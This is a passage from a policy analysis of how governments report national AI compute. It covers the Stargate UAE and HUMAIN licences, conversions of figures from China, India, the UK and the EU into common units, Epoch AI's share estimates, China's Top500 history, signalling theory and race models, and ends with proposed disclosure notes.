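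Approvals also can't show how many chips have arrived, whether they are running, or whether they are still there. American officials worry that chips sold in the Gulf could end up in China, where smuggled chips already make up a large share of the stock. The reporting requirements may give the US government information on all three points, but no other state sees it. They are close to the regular confidential declarations that researchers want states to make, except that here two companies report to a foreign government.

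The table compares the stages for the Abu Dhabi campus and for HUMAIN. It leaves out other data centres in the two countries.

| Stage | Abu Dhabi campus | HUMAIN |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | 1.9 GW by 2030, 6.6 GW by 2034 |
| Licensed in November 2025 | equivalent of 35,000 GB300s for G42, about 70 MW | equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, about 70 MW |
| Under construction | two buildings for 200 MW, partly finished in November 2025 | first 100 MW on the Red Sea coast, started by September 2026 |
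| Operating | nothing confirmed | Nvidia chips, probably 15 MW or less, and an unknown number from AMD |

In both columns, the licensed capacity is between 1 and 2 per cent of the largest announced figure, so a foreign government estimating what either country could train in 2026 should start from the licensed figure.

### Whose compute is it?

OpenAI presents Stargate UAE as part of a programme to help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". The project is sovereign mainly in its location and ownership. The site is on Emirati land, and Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips. G42 is close to the state because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls it, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

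American companies will run and use most of the compute. G42 (2025) describes the cluster as "being built by G42 for OpenAI", and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. The Commerce Department announced that the campus's compute is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud companies, with checks on their customers. OpenAI expects Emirati government offices, hospitals and schools to use its tools, but its announcement doesn't guarantee them a share of the capacity.

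Washington also attached political conditions. Reuters reported that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American technology. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) presents the approvals as a core part of American "compute diplomacy". The Emirati ambassador in Washington called them a milestone in a "trusted and enduring partnership" (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization*).

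It is therefore unclear whose declaration the 5 GW is. The two governments, G42 and OpenAI have all published figures for the project, and all gain from making it look large. Their agreement on the gigawatts is weak evidence because they launched the project together. Al Mubarak's "couple of thousand" chips is an unusually modest figure, but he was contrasting it with 35,000 to emphasise how fast the country was moving. The licence quantity is the most reliable figure because the Commerce Department can enforce it, but it is an American statement about what the UAE may have.

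An analyst who wants to add Stargate UAE to a national total has to choose a rule:

- Counting by territory makes all of it Emirati.
- Counting by ownership also makes it Emirati if G42 owns the chips, but it would credit Saudi Arabia with any chips HUMAIN owns in the United States.
- Counting by use makes most of it American.

The choice also matters for HUMAIN's 84 MW. All of it would be in Saudi Arabia, but 50 MW would serve the American customer and 34 MW would be for HUMAIN's cloud.

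A data centre's location is the best guide to which government could inspect it or shut it down, but is less useful for judging what the host country could train there. The UAE could seize the cluster on its soil in a crisis, but it would risk losing spare parts, software support and every future export licence. It would also need engineers able to run the cluster without its American operators. A rival that assigned all 253,000 H100e of the first block to the UAE would probably overestimate what Emirati developers could do with it in peacetime.

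Whichever rule analysts choose, they need to apply it to every country. ChinaTalk credits China with about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. By the same rule, the chips OpenAI uses in Abu Dhabi belong in the American total. Counting China's compute by use and the UAE's by territory would count some chips twice, including any that Chinese companies rented from an Emirati data centre.

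## The figures side by side, and the missing American one

China's latest total is about fifty times India's when both are converted to the same unit, but part of that difference comes from what each government decided to count. By most estimates, the United States has more AI compute than the rest of the world combined, but it publishes no total.

### Five cases in one unit

The table converts the main figures into H100e and into exaflops at dense FP16, the unit that China appears to use.

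| Published figure | Stage | What it covers | H100e | Exaflops (dense FP16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: 2,185 exaflops, June 2026 | holding | AI compute nationwide | 2.21 million | 2,185 |
| China: 2,592 exaflops, September 2026 | holding | AI compute nationwide | 2.62 million | 2,592 |
| India: 38,231 GPUs, March 2026 | committed by suppliers | private chips on a government portal | 48,000 | 47 |
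| UK: 21 "AI exaflops", 2025 | holding | government-funded machines | 5,400 | 5.4 |
| UK: 420 "AI exaflops", 2030 | target | government-funded machines | 106,000 | 105 |
| EU: seven gigafactories | target | subsidised private sites | at least 600,000 | at least 593 |
| UAE: 1 GW for Stargate UAE | announced | one cluster, mostly for American users | 2.02 million | 2,000 |

The Chinese rows assume dense ratings, and the British target assumes that officials keep counting at sparse FP8. India's row uses the mix of chips listed on the portal, the EU's uses the minimum in the tender, and the UAE's uses Epoch AI's projection for early 2028. The last column assumes that every chip at planned sites is half as fast at FP16 as at FP8, which overstates the figure for any site that uses Rubins. Saudi Arabia is missing because HUMAIN's plans overlap and mostly don't specify the chips.

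At the same precision and rating, the UK's 420 exaflops become about 105, which is about a twentieth of China's 2,185. Without that conversion, they would look like a fifth. Most of the British machines have yet to be built, so it is fairer to compare the two countries' targets for 2030, which makes the gap wider. China's target is 9,800 exaflops, and the UK's 105 would be about 1 per cent of it.

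The planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi would have 2.02 million H100e, close to the 2.21 million that China declared as its total AI compute for June 2026. But the two are close only in 8-bit arithmetic. If Rubin chips supply everything after the first 200 MW, the cluster would have about 1,050 exaflops at dense FP16, around half of China's total. The American licence of November 2025 allows G42 about 88,000 H100e, or 4 per cent of what China declared.

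The uncertainty about China's figure is larger than India's whole portal and the UK's 2030 target combined. The second official Chinese total for June, which Internet Info Agency reported, was 215 exaflops higher than the ministry's.

### What each government counts

An analyst can correct for a difference in precision with one division. A difference in coverage is harder to correct for, because a published total contains no information about the chips it leaves out. China's ministry claims to count AI compute throughout the country, while India and the UK count only what their public schemes offer.

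The British government estimates that the country's data-centre capacity for AI was about 0.5 GW in 2025. If those sites held H100s, there were 250,000 to 360,000 of them, depending on whether the half gigawatt includes cooling. At the rating ministers use for the AIRR, that is 1,000 to 1,400 "AI exaflops", more than twice the 420 they have promised for 2030. On that estimate, the UK would already have passed its target if its figure had the same coverage as China's.

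Whether India ranks above the UK depends on whether private chips count. India's portal lists about nine times as much compute as the British machines provide, but private companies own the Indian chips. India's publicly owned research supercomputers have the equivalent of about 2,000 H100s, compared with 5,400 for the UK. The EU's JUPITER, with 24,000, would rank between the two countries if private chips count and above both if they don't.

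Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" for investments that governments outside the United States support or help to arrange. These accounted for around 15 per cent of its AI sales in 2025. Governments promote the resulting projects as national, but companies appear to own most of them, according to Epoch AI.

The nationality of a privately owned chip can also be unclear, because its owner may be foreign. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares where AI supply-chain companies have their headquarters with where they operate. It covers the whole supply chain, from materials to finished models, but the same problem arises with compute. Switzerland has nine positions in the chain through its companies but only one on its territory, while Vietnam has one through its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor its operations in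 a country show by themselves that the government has control.

Stargate UAE would put the UAE well ahead of the minimum for all seven European gigafactories if compute is counted by where it is located, but the UAE could fall below India if compute is counted by who uses it.

China's share of the world's compute triples between the narrowest rule and the widest:

- **Owned and legally bought:** just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.
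- **Located in China:** about 10 per cent, including chips that China makes itself.
- **Located in China or rented abroad:** about 15 per cent, if ChinaTalk's estimate of a million H100e in foreign data centres is right.

The United States leads China on all three, but its lead shrinks from about fourteenfold to sevenfold to fivefold. The real lead by use is probably even smaller, because American companies own some of the chips that Chinese companies rent.

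The location of the chips determines which government can inspect them, but ownership matters too, because American and Chinese laws can require companies to hand over data that they hold abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, argues that owning compute gives a continent bargaining power, because foreign governments and companies would hesitate to cut it off if it owned a meaningful share of the world's total. Who uses the chips is the best guide to who could train a large model, but it is also the hardest of the three to observe.

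### The country without a total

Because private companies own most American AI compute, the nearest substitute for an official total is a set of estimates by Epoch AI. Epoch AI uses company accounts, analysts' research and press reports to estimate how many chips each chip maker has sold. It then assigns those chips to buyers, using further disclosures, capital spending and its own study of large data centres.

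Epoch AI calculates by this method that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Their share comes to about 14 million H100e of a world total of roughly 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million H100e to Google alone, most of it in the company's own chips. Google's compute was about three times the 1.61 million H100e that China's official total implies for the same date.

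The five companies' 14 million H100e can't serve as the American total. That figure includes chips in other countries, where the largest American cloud companies often build, and omits every other owner in the United States, such as xAI and CoreWeave. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, has 850 MW of active data-centre capacity. That is enough to run between 440,000 and 610,000 H100s, depending on whether the 850 MW includes cooling, so CoreWeave alone may already have as much compute as the seven gigafactories must eventually install.

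Company accounts have other limits as a source. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, so weeks or months can pass before the chips run. Some data centres also have several owners, and Epoch AI informally assigns them to the company that seems to control the compute. When OpenAI rents chips from Microsoft, Epoch AI counts them as Microsoft's.

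A federal survey of data-centre electricity would show where the chips are, since each site has an address, but it would give only a rough number of them. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that chips worth 15 million H100e needed over 10 GW. At that rate, a survey that found 10 GW of AI data centres in the United States would imply about 15 million H100e. But a gigawatt can support between half a million and two million H100e, so the true number could be between 5 and 20 million. The survey would also have to separate AI sites from ordinary ones, which the EU's database does not do.

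### How large is the American share?

Researchers have estimated national shares in several ways, with fairly similar results for the United States and less similar ones for China:

| Method | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known GPU clusters, by location | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Chip sales, by owner | end of 2025 | 71% for five companies | just over 5%, without smuggled chips |
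| Customs and production data, by location | since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI, which lists clusters and adds up their performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a paper from the same project, found that the UK, Germany and Japan, once leaders in supercomputing, now have only marginal shares. Such a list can include only clusters that researchers have found. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's data to compare countries, treat the Chinese entries as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. Yet the list gives China a larger share than the customs data do. The list may have missed even more American compute than Chinese, or China's share may have fallen since May 2025. Epoch AI's ownership data do show a declining Chinese share.

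Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records can show which countries the chips go to next without the need to find each data centre. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. The method is less reliable for chips that travel through a third country, and Chinese and Malaysian trade records differ by billions of dollars.

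The customs study also shows why a ranking should not simply count chips. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on slower models. Those shares imply that the average AI chip in China is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. Publishing the number of GPUs, as India does, would therefore make China's share of computing power look almost twice as large as it is.

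The customs estimate implies a rough American total of 14.4 million H100e (72 per cent of 20 million), or about 14,200 exaflops at dense FP16. If Washington had published that number for the end of 2025, it would have been nine times China's official 1,590 and 45 per cent above China's target for 2030. The calculation counts chips sold, some of which were not yet running, and applies a share for the whole period since 2022 to the stock at the end of 2025.

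The Star cites a wider range of 50 to 75 per cent, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centred AI and other policy analyses. That gives 9,900 to 14,800 exaflops. Even the bottom of the range roughly equals what China plans to have in 2030.

These estimates agree partly because they share data. Epoch AI, a private research group, produced all three rows of the table. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, a think-tank report on where democracies should build data centres, also cites Epoch AI's country shares, and economists at the American central bank use its figures for how much AI compute is in America. An error in Epoch AI's chip sales data would spread to much of the literature, and there is no other count that would reveal it.

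Dates matter as much as methods because the world's total is growing so fast. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that pace continued, the total reached about 36 million H100e in mid-2026. China's official total would then have fallen from 8 per cent of the world's compute to 6 per cent in six months, although it grew by 37 per cent. Dividing China's June figure by the world's total for December would make its share appear to have risen.

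The American share also overstates what the leading American developers can use for new models. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably goes to other work, such as choosing which advertisements and videos to show. In September 2026 it began publishing separate compute estimates for five leading developers, including OpenAI, broken down into research, training and running models (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the method). A foreign ministry interested in the next large training run would learn more from these estimates than from a national total.

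### Counting cloud regions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has tried to develop a measure that works for every country. Its 2023 report *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* said that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity. This overlooked China, where CAICT had published an estimate of 104 exaflops the year before, but it was a fair description of most OECD members.

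The organisation then worked with Oxford researchers on a method that needs no help from governments. It counts cloud regions, the places where a cloud company groups data centres and rents out their computing power. Researchers check each company's website and customer menus to record which types of AI chip customers can rent in each region, then add up the regions by country. The method covers nine companies that together account for over 70 per cent of the world's spending on public cloud services, according to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*.

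A smaller trial in 2023 covered six companies and found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies, 101 of them in OECD countries. Thirteen OECD members had chips suitable for training advanced models. Another four had only chips suitable for running them, and the remaining 21 had no AI chips from these companies.

Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu, who developed the method, also used it to study control in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025). The paper examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory, and the nationalities of the data centres' owners and the chip makers. They found AI data centres in only 33 countries, with just a handful in South America and Africa, as reported in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. One chip maker supplied almost all of these data centres.

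The three questions about location, ownership and chips separate cases that a single total would combine. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia is on Chinese soil, has a Chinese owner and uses Chinese chips. Stargate UAE is on Emirati land and probably has an Emirati owner, but it depends on American chips. The UK's Isambard-AI is publicly owned and located in Britain, but it also runs on American hardware, from Nvidia, so American export policy affects whether Britain can replace or expand it.

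Neither project can produce a national total, because cloud companies list the types of chip for rent but not how many of each they have. A region with eight H100s counts the same as one with 100,000.

The method also leaves out everything that customers can't rent from a large public cloud. Meta is one of the five largest owners of AI chips, but its chips don't count because it has no cloud business. Government machines such as Isambard-AI and JUPITER, the main subject of British and European announcements, don't count either. The OECD plans to add more companies, more chip types and other kinds of infrastructure. This would show more of the places that have AI chips, but calculating a total in exaflops would still require the companies to disclose how many chips they have in each region.

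## Whether these publications work as transparency between states

None of the five sets of figures would qualify as a formal declaration. China's quarterly total comes closest in scope because it covers a whole country at regular intervals, but nobody abroad can inspect the facilities behind it. The UK's figure covers only two machines, though outsiders can check almost everything about them. The Indian, European and Gulf figures mostly describe chips that suppliers have promised or that are not yet installed.

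### Five cases against five questions

| | Coverage | Unit | Stage | Regularity | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI compute nationwide, military share unclear | FP16, dense or sparse not stated | apparently installed | every quarter | estimates of chip supply |
| India | one public portal | GPUs, with a list of models | committed by suppliers | irregular answers to parliament | suppliers and users |
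| UK | government-funded machines | sparse FP8, inferred from chip counts | 21 exaflops running, 420 planned | no fixed schedule | chip counts, Top500, users |
| EU | seven subsidised sites | H100e | planned | one tender, with amendments | none until audits begin |
| Gulf states | separate campuses | gigawatts | announced | with each new deal | export licences, satellite images |

China's published total can be used to estimate the country's AI compute to within about a factor of two, and to track its growth since the end of 2025. It is a poor guide to what models China could train, because it combines fast chips with slow ones and large clusters with scattered racks.

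The British figure is accurate but covers less than 2 per cent of the country's AI capacity. India's count describes what a startup could rent under one scheme, and the portal's list of chip models and suppliers is more useful to a foreign ministry than the total. The European tender is the best-defined plan of the five, but it won't describe compute that Europe holds until EuroHPC has audited a site and started paying for it. The Gulf announcements fail as declarations, and the American export licences are a better guide to what either Gulf country can run.

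### What foreign governments gain, and what they miss

A regular official series can correct bad forecasts. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a projection by the market research firm IDC that China would have 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025 and 2,782 by 2028. The ministry reported 1,590 for the end of 2025 and 2,592 nine months later, so China had almost reached the 2028 forecast about two years early. Wider coverage may explain part of the rise, but the quarterly figures still gave foreign governments a reason to question the forecast within weeks.

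Officials also publish some supporting details. According to Huanqiu, the National Data Administration's report for 2025 counted 42 clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, and by mid-2026 there were 52. The same report labels the 1,590 exaflops as FP16, so the precision of that year's figure is known.

In theory, publishing a series also constrains the publisher, because a sudden break invites awkward questions. China's case suggests this constraint is weak. The ministry's figure rose about eightfold in early 2025, apparently because of a change of unit, and officials do not seem to have faced any consequences for leaving the jump unexplained.

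Officials also choose their definitions for readers at home. The vice-minister who announced 1,882 exaflops in April 2026 discussed affordable computing for small businesses and coordination with the electricity supply, Xinhua Daily Telegraph reported. Indian ministers were answering parliamentary questions about a subsidy scheme, and EuroHPC was writing for bidders. None of these readers needs to know how much compute the armed forces have. Small businesses also don't care which companies own the rest of the country's chips, but a foreign defence ministry does.

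Governments are not obliged to explain their published compute figures to foreign readers. A foreign analyst who asks China's ministry whether its computing speeds are for dense or sparse operations may never get a reply. The draft treaty on superintelligence would require parties to answer one another's questions within days.

Chinese officials could answer more of these questions than they used to. Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个，规模超890PB*, reports that the state's monitoring platform covered 857,000 petaflops in December 2025. That was 54 per cent of the national total, and the share rose to 72 per cent by the end of March. Officials could send computing jobs to only 96,000 petaflops, or 6 per cent, so they could observe far more of the country's compute than they could direct.

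### How outsiders have read the figures

The most striking misreading came in April 2026, when The Star carried a South China Morning Post story reporting that China's 1,882 exaflops was more than 6,000 times the country's computing power in the Top500 ranking. The headline presented the difference as "dark compute power".

The ratio implies that China's machines on the list had a combined speed of about 0.3 exaflops. Dividing 1,882 by 0.3 compares two different kinds of measurement. The 1,882 figure covers 16-bit operations across the whole country, apparently at rated speeds, while the 0.3 figure covers 64-bit operations measured in tests on the few machines whose owners submitted them.

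The story adjusts for the difference in precision, estimating that 1,882 exaflops would fall by a factor of roughly 8 to 16, to between 120 and 230, at the Top500's standard. The adjusted figure is still 400 to 700 times the Chinese total on the list.

Even the corrected range is uncertain, because the right divisor depends on the chip. If all of China's chips were H100s, the total would be about 65 exaflops at FP64, or about 127 using the chips' Tensor Cores, which is near the bottom of the range. If they were all Blackwell Ultras, it would be about 1 exaflops. China has a mixture of chips, so converting its total accurately requires knowing how many it has of each.

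The remaining gap doesn't imply hidden compute either. A vice-minister had announced the supposedly hidden compute at a press conference, and the same method would show a large gap for the United States too. America's three fastest listed machines have a combined 4.2 exaflops, and the estimate of 14,200 exaflops for the whole country is about 3,400 times that. Including the other American machines on the list would lower the ratio, but most large cloud companies don't submit theirs.

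Two months later, a single new machine showed how little the ratio means. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, entered the Top500 at 2.2 exaflops. If China's other entries stayed about the same, the ratio of its national total to its Top500 total fell from 6,000 to roughly 900, even though its AI compute grew by 16 per cent over the same period.

Readers had made a similar mistake in October 2023. Tom's Hardware's *China Wants 300 ExaFLOPS of Compute Power by 2025* gave China's current total as 197 exaflops without stating a precision. Eadline calculated that reaching that total would take some 18,000 average Top500 machines. At the price of El Capitan, the leading American supercomputer, the extra 100 exaflops would cost $30 billion. In a comment on the original story, one reader assumed FP64 and calculated that the increase would require three to four million H100s. Another replied that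 FP16 was more likely for AI, and that about 100,000 would be enough at that precision.

Both readers were probably wrong, because the Chinese plan seems to count compute at FP32 precision and includes ordinary servers. A foreign analyst could have worked out the precision from the plan, but neither Eadline nor the two readers mention it.

Specialists have also overlooked the official total. ChinaTalk complained that American policy on China's compute could rest only on "hunches", and asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their capacity served Chinese customers, but none would answer. Yet neither its count of chips nor its companion estimate based on demand uses the ministry's total, which came up only when a reader posted a link to an official speech. The total would have been a useful comparison, because with dense ratings it is not far below ChinaTalk's count of chips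 inside China.

ChinaTalk may have had good reasons to distrust an official number with no breakdown, but it does not discuss any. The figure had been public for weeks, so publishing it was not enough to get it included in an analysis where it was needed.

### China's exit from the Top500

The Top500 is an older form of voluntary disclosure, and its history shows how such disclosure can end. In 2017 China had 202 machines on the list and the United States had 143, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*. The United States began restricting processor sales to Chinese centres in 2015 and tightened its controls in 2019 and 2022. It also put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign buyers, because it believed they were helping to build military machines. The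 national centre in Shenzhen was among them, according to ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities*.

In 2022 a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the halt to 2023. The leading research centres may have stopped before other owners did. China still had more machines on the 2022 list than any other country (Chik, *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*), so a reader who only counted entries would have missed the change.

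Outsiders guessed at the missing information. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, thought in 2023 that China might already be running three exascale machines, more than any other country. According to Ling, he speculated that Chinese officials feared taking first place would provoke further American restrictions. Chinese colleagues had told him they were not permitted to submit to the list.

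China kept publishing national totals during this period, even as laboratories withheld details of their machines. One reason may be that a total does not identify any computing centre that Washington could add to a sanctions list.

China then returned to the top of the TOP500 list. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported in June that the Shenzhen machine had reached 2.198 exaflops, about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak. Dongarra had recently inspected it in person, according to World Trade Scanner's *China's LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race*. LineShine kept first place in November, but Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counted only 18 Chinese machines on the list, against 163 American ones.

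The declarations are therefore selective. Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) reported five publicly verified exascale computers, of which only LineShine is Chinese. Its designers started work on the hardware in 2023, so it can't be one of the three machines that Dongarra thought were already running that year. If he was right, those three are still missing from the verified count.

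Experts interviewed by Reuters were more surprised by China's decision to submit LineShine to the TOP500 than by its speed. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California suggested that Beijing wanted to convince the world that export controls had failed. People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) is consistent with this. China stopped disclosing when it looked dangerous to do so and resumed with a result that made it look strong. The ministry could likewise stop publishing its quarterly total when disclosure looks dangerous and resume when the figure makes China look strong.

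### Cheap talk and costly signals

Scholars of international relations call a statement cheap talk if a government loses nothing by making it, even if it proves false. A rival learns little from such a statement because strong and weak governments can make it equally easily. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can use costs to make a message believable. They can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their hands with a public commitment, so that voters will punish them if they back down.

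Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) adds two more. Installment costs are fixed costs that a government will have to pay later, such as maintaining a foreign base. Reducible costs are ones it has already paid but can recover by keeping its word. In his experiments, signals of the first three kinds were more convincing than free ones only when their cost was high, while reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low.

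*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies these four types to AI. It classes accounting tools for AI chips in data centres as an installment cost because somebody has to keep running them. By that standard, China's monitoring platform would be a better signal than the total it helps produce, if outsiders could see the results.

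A target, such as the UK's 420 exaflops, commits a government only weakly. Ministers may be embarrassed if they miss it, but they never published a full definition of an "AI exaflop", so they could come closer to the target by counting 4-bit operations. Voters may punish a government for building too little, but that doesn't reassure a rival worried that it will build too much. China far exceeded its own 2025 target, and nobody at home had reason to complain.

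A budget line is more convincing, but only as the government spends the money. Until then it is the kind of installment cost that Quek warns about, because the government may never make the later payments. The UK's Labour government, for example, cancelled the first Edinburgh supercomputer in 2024. The EU's €4 billion for the second phase of its gigafactories is even less convincing, because it depends on a budget that does not yet exist.

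Passing or repealing a law takes more effort than making a speech, but the EU's regulation commits EuroHPC to a procedure rather than a number of chips. The regulation makes Europe more likely to try to build gigafactories, but it doesn't show how many Europe will finish.

A working machine is the strongest of the four because somebody has paid for it and it proves a capability directly when it runs a public test. LineShine would be hard to fake, because all 13.8 million of its processor cores have to work together on one problem while the machine draws about 42 megawatts. But this proof covers only one machine, whose peak FP16 speed of 11 exaflops was half a per cent of China's AI compute in June 2026.

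China's quarterly total fits the theory less well, because Fearon's signals concern what a government intends to do and the total reports what it has. The total's credibility therefore depends on how likely a false number is to be exposed and on what would happen if it were. The independent chip counts create some risk of exposure, but their error ranges are so wide that the ministry could exaggerate by a third without anyone being able to prove it.

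Even a statement that is easy to make can carry information if it might provoke a reaction. Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that threats are informative because governments make them knowing how dangerous it is to change a rival's view of their intentions. By analogy, a high Chinese compute total would be believable if Beijing expected it to bring tighter export controls. If Beijing instead hopes to persuade Washington that the controls are useless, as Goodrich suspects, it has a reason to exaggerate. Foreign readers don't know which motive is stronger, so they can't simply adjust the figure up or down.

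### Could more figures feed a race?

Publishing national compute figures could make rivals hurry, because a government that learns it is behind, or only slightly ahead, may cut corners.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study this problem with a mathematical model. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology. Each has a research capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The probability that the first state wins is:

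e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead produces a win. If the first state leads by 0.1, it wins 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 99 per cent when *m* is 50. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

In this model, when capabilities are made public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. The first effect is larger in most races. Compared with each state knowing only its own capability, public information makes a disaster more likely only when decisiveness is high, meaning that a slight advantage nearly guarantees victory.

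It is hard to tell whether the United States and China are in a close race. Estimated American compute at the end of 2025 was about nine times China's official total, which suggests that they are far apart. But The Star's story also cites a Stanford report that the performance gap between the two countries' leading models has largely closed. An American official could be reassured by the compute figures and alarmed by the model comparison.

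Experimental evidence also supports the objection. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' position in the race affected how often they chose unsafe development, while their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict it. This weakens the model's reassuring prediction that a state far behind competes less. China has not given up, since it plans to multiply its AI compute sixfold between 2025 and 2030. However, the participants were playing a simplified game, whereas a government has advisers, allies and years to reconsider.

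Secrecy can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a state that overestimates its rival invests too much in speed and too little in safety. They give the example of the Manhattan Project, which the United States pursued without knowing how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. The guesses about China's hidden exascale machines followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, because nobody outside China could rule them out.

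*Racing to Ruin* (2026) makes a related point about companies. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company in its model wants to stop only if its rivals stop too. If they can't observe one another well, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to stop first. National compute totals would help only a little, since an outsider can't tell from a stock of chips whether its owner has stopped training.

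On balance, the objection is a reason to be careful about publishing new capabilities, but not about explaining figures that are already public. Rivals know the 1,882-exaflop figure. If they also know the numerical precision it refers to, they are less likely to believe in a hidden stock 6,000 times larger than expected, a belief that could speed up a race.

Governments will still worry about how much they reveal. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that many arms treaties fail because inspections that reveal enough to detect cheating may also expose military secrets. AI makes this problem worse because civilian and military users can use the same chips. Foreign observers may see even private American compute as state power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google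 DeepMind's achievements this way.

### The smallest useful additions

Five short notes would remove most of the errors in foreign readings without revealing a single site:

- the precision, and whether the speeds are dense or sparse
- the stage: working, installed, ordered or planned
- the coverage, including whether the figure counts private, military, ordinary and foreign-hosted machines
- the date to which the figure applies
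- any change in these definitions since the last figure

The UK could supply all five in one sentence: "21 exaflops at sparse FP8, running in July 2025 on Isambard-AI alone, with no change of definition." This assumes the official figure excludes Dawn, which the government has not made clear. The most important word in India's version would be "committed". Abu Dhabi could narrow the range of possible chip counts by stating whether its gigawatt figure includes cooling.

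China already publishes notes like these with other statistics. In its yearly report on the economy, the National Bureau of Statistics says that its figures are preliminary and exclude Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It also says that it gives the size of the economy in current prices but calculates growth in constant prices. Without the note on prices, a reader could mistake inflation for growth, just as a reader of the compute series could mistake a change in numerical precision for an increase in chips.

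LineShine shows how much a country can disclose while still keeping secrets. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, lists the machine's peak speed as 2.7 exaflops at FP64, 5.4 at FP32, 11 at FP16 and 40.2 for 8-bit integers, so anyone can compare it with another machine at the same precision. But the report does not name the manufacturer of the processors or describe how they were made, probably the details China most wants to keep from American export officials.

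The easiest addition would be a notice of revisions. When the Chinese ministry reported 748 exaflops for March 2025, it could also have given the total in the old unit. That would probably have been a little over 90 exaflops, compared with 90 three months earlier.
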